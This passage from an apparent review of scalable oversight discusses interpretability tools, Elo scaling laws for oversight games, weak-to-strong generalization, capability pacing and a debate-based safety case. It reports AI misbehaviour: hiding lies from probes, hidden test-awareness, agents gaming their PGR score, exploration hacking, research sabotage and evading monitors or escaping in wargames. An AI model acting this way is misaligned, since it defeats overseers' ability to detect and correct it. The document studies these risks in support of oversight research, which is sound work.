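Sparse autoencoders can score much higher, but the score can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few extremely large values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder that captured only this direction would score 99.9%. One of their autoencoders scored 99.96% while missing 33% of the variance in all other directions. Handling the dominant direction separately reduced the error in reconstructing the rest by up to 33.9%.

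Even an accurate reconstruction may use the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data built from known features. In the more realistic version of the test, all four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. They mostly found the most active features. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because it would tend to miss a harmful aim that rarely affects the model's behavior.

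The loss can be large in a capable model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Larger autoencoders reduce the error, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that part of it stays roughly constant as they grow.

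None of these figures shows how the loss changes as the subject model grows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to showing this because they trained NLAs for three Claude models. The NLA for Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three, explained less variance than the NLAs for the two Haiku models but did best on four of five practical tests. The comparison is only suggestive, since the amount of training also differed, but it shows that an NLA can explain less of a model's activations and still be more useful.

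Probes have no comparable score because they don't try to reconstruct anything. A probe can accurately detect one property while leaving the rest of the computation unexamined, and a linear probe may miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form. Labels are likely to become a problem as models improve. Developers can train a lie detector only on statements whose truth they know, and they have to hope it also works on claims they can't check.

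Compute also limits how much of a transcript an NLA can examine. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. That is only about 1% of an agent transcript a million tokens long. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging neighboring activations so that one description could cover many tokens. Up to a point, this made it easier to detect that a model had invented information, because the signs were present throughout the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up at only a few tokens, and averaging could hide a brief harmful thought for the same reason.

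Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This takes much less work than interpreting activations, but it shows only what the model writes down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These comparisons are between model generations, so they don't isolate the effect of size. NLAs already reveal some of what written reasoning omits. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, it found signs in the NLA descriptions 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never wrote this down. Written reasoning is therefore not robust to scaling up, and its decline makes tools that read activations more important.

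### Turning a reading into a reward

If an interpretability tool detects bad behavior, developers may be tempted to train the model until the tool stops detecting it. Suppose they penalize the model whenever a probe for lying gives a high score. The model can avoid the penalty by not lying, or by lying while representing the lie in a way the probe misses. The probe measures one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, which leaves many other ways to represent the lie. Both strategies earn the same reward, so the probe's score has become a proxy reward, open to reward hacking like any other. Developers also lose a way of noticing the problem, because after this training a low score could mean either that the model is honest or that the probe is missing its lies.

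The same applies to NLAs. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an essay about the method, warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions would encourage them to satisfy the reader, making the descriptions less useful in audits.

Developers can create a weaker version of this problem without training on the signal. Suppose a flaw in the training process gives every version of a model the same hidden aim, and an audit finds it 58% of the time, so each version has a 42% chance of passing. If the developers train three versions and release any that passes, at least one will pass about 80% of the time, assuming the audits err independently. This is best-of-n selection with the audit as the proxy. Fixing the cause of the flaw, as Anthropic's researchers could do once they found the mistranslated training data, doesn't depend on making the tool's output look good.

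Training can also make the tool worse. NLA training rewards descriptions for allowing accurate reconstruction, which is only a proxy for helping an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing followed several NLAs through 500 training steps. Scores on every practical test improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs became worse at revealing how a model had solved a math problem and when a book had been written, although the reconstruction reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with reward models.

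False details can survive in a description because they hardly affect reconstruction. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model ranked the true description of an activation above a description of another activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one or more claims falsified, the model ranked the true description higher only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can therefore contain enough information to identify an activation and still be unreliable on the claim an auditor cares about.

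Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes false details more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate in Claude models was substantial but roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased with training in three families of open models. Chen limited the increase by rewarding descriptions for capturing the whole range of activations that fit them, instead of a single point.

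Bazzani and Mossing tried the more direct remedy of rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. Using the reward only for 50 extra steps at the end made the descriptions substantially more accurate without making them vague. But a judge can check only claims about the text that the model read. Auditors most need claims about the model's unwritten reasoning, and there is usually nothing to check those against.

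### Relative scale: who reads the model

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether one language model could explain the neurons of another. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activity. Scores were higher when the explainer was more capable and lower when the model being explained was larger. The method therefore depended on relative scale, since growth in the model being explained could offset improvements in the explainer.

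By the most generous measure in that study, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Cammarata's newer estimates are far higher, and he credits better tools and changes in how developers design models. If he is right, the 2023 results reflect weak explainers and older designs more than a lasting limit. However, the explainers and the subjects both changed, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if only the subjects improved.

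Activation oracles and NLAs start from a copy of the subject, so the overseer improves whenever the subject does, as in amplification, and the gap between them doesn't grow. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs can reveal knowledge the subject can't state. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. A stronger overseer may therefore have less need for an NLA when examining a weak model, but developers of the most capable model have no stronger overseer.

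A copy may also share the subject's limitations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. Both the model and its copy might respond to the trigger without being able to describe it. A simpler tool such as a probe could still detect the trigger.

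Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLAs may be honest even when they are copied from a model that deceives people, because training rewards them for describing everything in the activation. Their audit provides some support, since the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model and still revealed that model's motive. But the model's aim was to exploit reward models, and nothing in its training gave it a reason to mislead an NLA.

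The investigator using the tools must also be capable enough. In two-thirds of the AuditBench runs that offered a basic text-completion tool, the investigator never used it. Automating the tool produced the best results in the benchmark, though Sheshadri and colleagues expect this automation to matter less as investigators improve. More capable subjects may also be better at concealing their aims. The main AuditBench experiments used one investigator and one base model, so they can't show whether investigators or subjects would gain more from greater capability.

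## Measuring the capability gap and raising the overseer in steps

Greater general capability could help an overseer find problems, or it could help the overseen model hide them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compares the two effects by treating oversight as a game between two players. The Guard is the overseer, and Houdini tries to get something past it, such as a false answer or a hidden flaw in a program. Language models played both roles against one another, and each model got a separate Elo rating for each role.

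If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with the same Elo rating, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 in the Elo formula are conventions from chess.

A model may be better at evading oversight than at carrying it out. Rating the two skills separately makes it possible to measure this asymmetry, which worried Garrabrant.

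### From general ability to skill at oversight

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at the game to be flat below some level of general ability, where a model can't play properly. Above that level, they expected skill to rise in a roughly straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, then stay flat.

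They checked this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11 and 16, because they can follow any move by the opponent with one that makes the two add up to five. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the expected curve, with some exceptions among the weaker models. Once a program used the winning strategy, a more capable model couldn't write a better one.

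Testing only a few models can mislead a developer. An overseer's skill may stay flat for several generations before it starts to climb, or it may climb and then level off while its opponent's skill keeps rising.

### Why the slopes matter

On the rising part of the curve, the slope is how many points of task skill a model gains for each point of general ability. The overseer and its opponent have separate slopes.

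Suppose the overseer's slope is 1, its opponent's is 0.5, and the two start level at the task. If both gain 200 points of general ability, the overseer gains 200 task points and its opponent gains 100. The overseer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%. With the slopes reversed, it falls to 36%. The gap in general ability stays the same in both cases, so keeping the overseer's general ability equal to its opponent's is not enough if general ability helps the opponent more at the task.

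If only the opponent improves, the rate at which oversight decays depends on the opponent's slope. A slope near zero would make the scheme robust to relative scale, at least over the range measured. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and has a steep slope, while its opponent has a shallow one.

### The result for debate

In the debate experiment, two debaters (the Houdinis) defended opposing answers over three rounds, and then a judge (the Guard) read the transcript and picked a winner. The experiment used thirteen models and 20 questions from each of four datasets.

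On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The pattern was similar for logic problems and for questions about long passages that the judge couldn't see. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both ratings stayed mostly flat.

By the slope criterion this is very promising, because a better judge helps and better debaters do no harm. It also fits the finding by Carro and colleagues that their weakest model judge did worse with debate. But Engels and colleagues expected the flat line, because the debaters oppose each other, and when a more capable model plays both sides, the honest side improves along with the dishonest one. The result is therefore no evidence about how debate works when the liar is more capable than its honest opponent, or when the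 debaters cooperate.

### Nested oversight

If the gap between an overseer and a policy is too large, developers can try to cross it in steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one, and so on up to the most capable model. Amplification similarly makes its overseer more capable with each distillation cycle.

Smaller steps make each check easier, but they add more checks, and every one has to succeed. If the checks succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each check.

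Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final policy is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. In the first case, an overseer leads an opponent of equal general ability by 400 task points. In the second, it has no lead.

| Number of steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Chain succeeds if the overseer leads by 400 | Chain succeeds with no lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 1% |
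| 2 | 400 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 27% | 0.03% |

With the lead, the overseer is still 400 points behind if there is only one check. With two steps, it is level with its opponent in each check and wins both 25% of the time. With four steps, it is 200 points ahead in each check and wins each one 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time, the highest rate for any number of steps. With eight steps, each check succeeds 85% of the time, but the chain has twice as many checks, so it succeeds less often overall.

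Without the lead, the overseer is always behind, however small the steps. Its chance of success in each check approaches 50% as the steps shrink but never reaches it, so every extra step makes the chain less likely to succeed. Smaller steps help only if the overseer already has an advantage.

Even a 33% success rate is far too low for a safety method. A lead of 1,000 points would raise the best result to 96%, with five steps. If developers repeated such a chain for each new generation of models, at least one failure would be more likely than not within 18 generations. As a comparison with other dangerous technologies, Engels and colleagues point out that the United States requires aircraft to have fewer than 1 fatality per 100,000 hours.

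### The estimated success rates

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to the slopes from four games, using the best number of steps for each. For a policy 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, they estimated these rates:

| Game | The overseer's task | Side with the steeper slope | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
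| Mafia | Find a secret enemy through group discussion | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the rates in the other games, but it is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. The judge has therefore lost almost all of its ability to distinguish right from wrong answers. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. All the rates fall further as the policy gets stronger.

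Having the steeper slope also doesn't guarantee that the overseer will succeed. The overseer has the steeper slope in Mafia and Wargames, yet its estimated chance of success in both is low. The slopes show how the balance shifts as both sides improve, but the current chance of winning also depends on where the two lines start.

A 400-point gap is also larger than any in the data. The 14 models in the study had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the estimates assume that the straight lines continue beyond the models tested. If either side's skill levels off, the real rates could be much higher or lower.

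Engels and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They prompted models to act as adversaries, but a model trained to evade oversight might find better strategies. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like, so they are an imperfect measure of general ability. The researchers also tested only single checks and assumed that the checks in a chain are independent. If two checks each succeed half the time and tend to succeed in the same cases, the chain could succeed up to 50% of the time instead of 25%. Mistakes in one check could also make the next one harder, which would lower the rate.

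In Backdoor Code, the overseer wins by noticing a planted flaw. Nested oversight also needs each model that passes the check to be trustworthy enough to oversee the next one. An overseer that always caught bad models would keep developers from relying on them, but it wouldn't supply a good model to replace them.

### Performance gap recovered

A different measure applies when the overseer teaches the policy instead of trying to catch it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how well a strong model can learn a task from a weaker model's labels. They hoped that the strong model, the student, would already know how to do the task, so that even flawed labels could bring out its ability. They use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where the student outperforms its weak overseer in this way.

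The OpenAI researchers measured the effect with three training runs:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and recorded its accuracy, the weak performance.
2. The small model labeled new examples, and they trained a large model on those labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They trained the large model on correct labels instead, which gives the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

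(weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. The denominator is a capability gap, measured in percentage points of accuracy on the task. Later studies, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), use the same procedure.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by a factor of up to 10 million. Students nearly always did better than their overseers, but the amount depended on the task:

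| Task | Share of the gap that plain training recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak overseers, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest overseers, and sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

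On the language tasks, the researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the overseer's labels. With the weakest overseer and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change helped less, and sometimes did harm, when the gap between overseer and student was small.

The poor result on preferences matters most for reward modeling, because reward models are trained to predict preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

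### When the student copies the overseer's mistakes

A student that fits its labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the gap was large. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites later distillation experiments with the same pattern, in which too many teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. As with reward models, developers have to stop training at the right time, and they can't tell from the training labels when that is.

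Larger students copied their overseers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, which is encouraging for robustness to relative scale. But the overseers were small language models, and a large model may have no ready way to represent their mistakes. It may find human mistakes much easier to imitate because it has read a great deal of human writing. Burns and colleagues list this as one of two important differences between their experiments and the real problem. The other is that their students had already seen human-level work on similar tasks during pretraining, and abilities beyond the human level might be harder to bring out.

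The student in these experiments also has no reason to mislead anyone. A high PGR is evidence that weak labels can bring out an honest model's abilities, but not that the overseer would notice if a model were hiding something. The Elo ratings of Engels and colleagues come closer to measuring whether the overseer would notice.

### What newer work adds

An overseer's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its student will do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student that is right 60% of the time and reaches 75% by learning from an overseer that is right 70% of the time. It attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the two models know different things.

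Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a related result for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Such a student absorbs only some of its overseer's errors, because it can't represent the rest. In one example, two groups of overseers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with the first group and 6 with the second. They also proved that even unlimited unlabeled data can't always reveal which overseer is better for the student, and in those cases developers need some correct labels to find out. The proofs don't apply directly to fine-tuning a whole language model, but they show that no single number for the capability gap can be enough in general.

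The gains can also disappear in unfamiliar conditions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately corrupted photographs. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its weak overseer, so the PGR was negative.

PGR can also mislead in the other direction. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to teach one with 14 billion. On general-knowledge questions, the small model was right 52.6% of the time, and the large one was right 79.4% of the time before training and 87.0% after training on correct labels. Burns and colleagues' formula would give the large model a PGR of 0.78 before it had learned anything from its overseer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring improvement from the large model's accuracy before training instead.

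The highest PGR so far on a hard task came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. The overseer model had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

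This nearly closes the gap on the kind of task where Burns and colleagues recovered only 10%, although the models and data were different. The best method also worked on math and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's preferences properly.

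The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they changed one uncertain prediction at a time to learn the correct answer from the score. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, without using the weak overseer. PGR is a proxy, so a method that an agent finds by maximizing it needs testing on data the agent never had access to.

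*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) requires less ability from the weak overseer. The weak model criticizes the strong model's answers and doesn't have to know the right ones. The strong model then learns to give the answers it would have given after reading the criticism, even when it sees none. The criticism can be incomplete, but it has to be useful and not misleading, so the overseer still needs a minimum level of ability.

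### Stepping through intermediate models

Burns and colleagues also tested a version of nested oversight, in which each student labels the data for the next, larger one. On chess puzzles, going through two intermediate models gave a clearly higher PGR than training the final student directly, especially for the largest students. The method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preferences.

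They consider this pattern natural because PGR fell with a larger gap only in chess, but that may not fully explain it. Suppose each step recovers 10% of the distance between the current teacher's performance and the next student's ceiling. Three equal steps would then recover about 19% of the full gap, compared with 10% for a single step. If the preference task gained nothing from stepping, the later steps probably recovered less than the first. One possible reason is that each student inherited its teacher's mistakes and passed them on.

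Filtering the labels may help with this. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from a teacher's activations whether each of its labels was correct, and kept only the labels with the highest estimates. They then trained a series of models on chess puzzles, ending with one that had 14 billion parameters:

| How the 14-billion-parameter student learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
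| Directly from the smallest model, no filter | 38.1% |
| Through a chain, no filter | 39.1% |
| Directly from the smallest model, with filter | 44.1% |
| Directly from an 8-billion-parameter model, with filter | 46.1% |
| Through a chain, with filter | 48.2% |
| From correct labels | 40.0% |

The chain added 4.1 points with the filter and only 1 point without it. Weak labels did better than correct ones here mainly because the filter also selected more useful puzzles. When the researchers put correct labels on the puzzles the filter had chosen for the smallest model, the student solved 43.6%, nearly the same as with the weak labels.

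But training the filter required puzzles with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that a filter trained on one set of questions also works on another set in the same format, which would let developers train it on easy questions and use it on hard ones. It worked less well when the format changed. A chain that leads to tasks no person can check would have to rely on this kind of transfer at every step.

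### Are successive models close enough?

Raising the overseer in steps works best when each model is only slightly more capable than its overseer. *Contrastive Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the overseer was closer in size to the student. For example, a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with an overseer of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. A capability gap can also develop unintentionally, as when Kenton and colleagues trained a policy until it was more capable than the fixed judge scoring it.

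Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), depends on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities won't jump by a large amount when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the model and its overseer widens, and plan to use AI systems to help with oversight. If continuity holds, developers can test their methods as they go and prepare only for the next several scales, without needing a scheme that works at every scale.

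This assumption concerns inputs, not time. Shah and colleagues allow that AI research may speed itself up, so that a gradual series of models appears within a short period. The steps between models would then be small, but developers might have too little time to check each one. A lab may also skip steps by using ten times as much computing power for its next model, which is not a gradual increase in inputs. It could train intermediate models to serve as overseers, but that would cost money and delay the release.

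Among the models that Engels and colleagues used, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 85 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash on Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.3 70B was 48 points ahead of Llama 3 70B, and Llama 3.1 8B was 24 points ahead of Llama 3 8B. These gaps are all much smaller than 400 points, though the models are now old and newer ones may be further apart.

Closeness in general ability is still not enough, because a small gap in general ability can be a large one in the skill that matters. If both slopes are 1 and neither side has a lead at equal general ability, an overseer facing an 85-point gap wins 38% of the time. With a 400-point lead, it wins 86% of the time. If neither side has a lead but the opponent's slope is 3, the same 85 points become 255 at the task, and the overseer wins only 19% of the time.

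The smallest possible step is a single training update. The commenter who discussed relative scale with Garrabrant assumed that one more update does not make a model much better, which suggests letting each version oversee the next. The general gap at each step would then be close to zero. But a chain of 1,000 independent checks would almost certainly fail even if the overseer had a 400-point lead and a 91% chance of success at each check. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, the overseer would need a lead of about 1,600 points at each check.

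That calculation is too pessimistic. Two versions one update apart are nearly identical, and so are the checks on them, so the results of those checks would be far from independent. At the other extreme, if all the checks succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed about 91% of the time. Nobody has measured where real training falls between these extremes.

The overseer can also lose its lead through small updates. If its slope is 1 and its opponent's is 2, then 400 points of general improvement reduce its lead by 400 points, whether the improvement happens in one release or in 1,000 updates. The assumption that one more update changes little can justify trusting an overseer for the next update if it was strong enough for the last one. Over a whole training run, developers would need to keep measuring both ratings and stop when the overseer's lead became too small.

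## What to do with a scheme that fails a test

Reward modeling, debate, amplification and interpretability each fail at least one of the three tests, and developers are building more capable models anyway. Garrabrant conceded in 2018 that people might have to depend on schemes that aren't robust to scale, but said they should know this and take care not to push the schemes too far. One reader of his post worried about the opposite mistake, that someone might drop a promising idea because it doesn't scale, when others could have repaired it.

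Developers can take care with a scheme that fails a test by limiting how capable the AI is or what they use it for, making sure that it stops safely, or adding a second scheme that works where the first does not.

### Staying within a capability range

A developer can state the range of capability in which a scheme has worked, use the scheme only within that range, and retest it on every new model. For debate, the range might begin where the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and end where the critic can win with false objections. The developer needs a measure that tracks whatever breaks the scheme, and needs the test result before the model has left the range.

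A recent test of hacking ability illustrates the second problem. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute has built. With their safeguards off, the two models broke into it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the Institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

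If a developer had declared a scheme safe for any model that couldn't solve this test, the results would have given no warning before a model crossed that limit. More attempts with the earlier model might not have helped much. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, and even a true rate of zero doesn't show how close the next model is to succeeding. Once a model succeeds every time, the test can't distinguish it from a stronger one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

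A continuous score such as pretraining loss might give earlier warning. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

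Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
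|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable by 12 points. Kaplan also warned that developers can shift the loss by changing how they train a model or format the evaluation. A limit on loss could push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

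*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming the limit. A model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also expect an overhang, in which companies keep discovering better training methods that they aren't yet allowed to use. If a company then broke the limit, its models could improve very quickly, and a scheme with a narrow range can't survive that kind of jump. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because it would gain time and others could amend it.

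Anthropic prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most useful measure for judging an oversight scheme, since Engels and colleagues found that skill at evading oversight can grow at a different rate from general ability.

Retesting also has to keep pace with improvements in models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on code that the models had not trained on. The loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall that used to take a year therefore takes about seven weeks. Equal falls in loss need not bring equal gains in ability, but a developer who retests once a year would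 now miss several times as much change. Retesting after a set amount of measured improvement, rather than once a year, would be safer.

When a ceiling is hard to verify, it is sensible to treat an uncertain result as a failed test. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it was testing an upcoming model called Astra. Its highest danger level for hacking, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. But that work was already under way, so Astra may have passed the limit before anyone knew, and tests during training would shorten that delay.

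### Limiting the damage from errors

Developers can also use an imperfect scheme in settings where a single error does little harm. The most detailed example is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines a safety case for an AI that does research inside an AI company. In a safety case, developers lay out their reasoning and evidence for believing that one particular use of a system will be safe. The paper focuses on the danger of sabotage, such as faked results.

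In their plan, the AI works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as how to improve a method for removing knowledge from a model, and let it use the computers freely for perhaps 12 hours. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. A second copy of the AI, which can't run code, advises researchers in conversations that the company logs and monitors.

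Developers train the AI through debate and continue this training while they use it, with debates about its answers and actions. As a stricter check on the final paper, another version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
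3. Continued training stops the error rate from rising much during use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. If debate always rewarded the right behavior, the total harm compared with an aligned system would grow no faster than ρk√T. If debate is wrong in a share ε of cases, the limit becomes ρk√T + ρεT. With 100 times as many decisions, the first term grows 10-fold and the second 100-fold. Over a long deployment, most of the possible harm therefore comes from errors that debate can't correct, however often the developers retrain.

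The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes 10, and the AI performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. If the errors are random, a run has about a 1 in 10 million chance of containing 10 of them. But an AI trying to sabotage research could behave perfectly in nine of every ten runs and make 10 errors in the other. Its average error rate would be the same, yet it would succeed in 10% of runs. The developers therefore need to limit the errors in each run as well as the average. Resetting the data center makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

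The plan also depends on scale, because Buhl and colleagues assume that the AI is not extremely superhuman. From this they argue that it can't do too much harm from inside the data center and can't manipulate its own training. They describe the system as slightly superhuman but don't say how to measure where "extremely" begins, so a developer would need to combine the plan with a tested capability range. Continued training complicates this because it may make the AI more capable during use and reduce the number of actions the AI needs for sabotage.

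Debate also has a floor, because the debaters must learn to play well. They might not if they use exploration hacking, which means avoiding some successful strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out and call it a major gap. One of their ideas is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't avoiding successful strategies. However, the test could miss exploration hacking if the debaters are copies of one model and avoid the same strategies.

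The third dependence is on relative scale. Their version uses prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. It also needs human judgments without large systematic errors, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts. The protocol needs stable arguments too, though a failure there only makes the AI less useful.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety case this way with 2025 techniques. Even a complete safety case of this kind would apply only where errors are tolerable. If a few errors can cause a catastrophe, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late.

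### Stopping safely

If developers can't guarantee that a model will stay within its range, they can try to make leaving the range harmless. Yudkowsky's answer to the omnipotence test was an AI that pauses when it gains an ability nobody has approved. *Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI has built outside the models. It tracks models running in the company's research and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down, whereas the earlier pause button left the AI running if the programmer fell asleep.

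The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system decides to stop the model. A monitor that takes five minutes to detect a problem can prevent an attack that takes ten minutes, but not one that a faster model completes in two, so the scheme still depends on relative scale.

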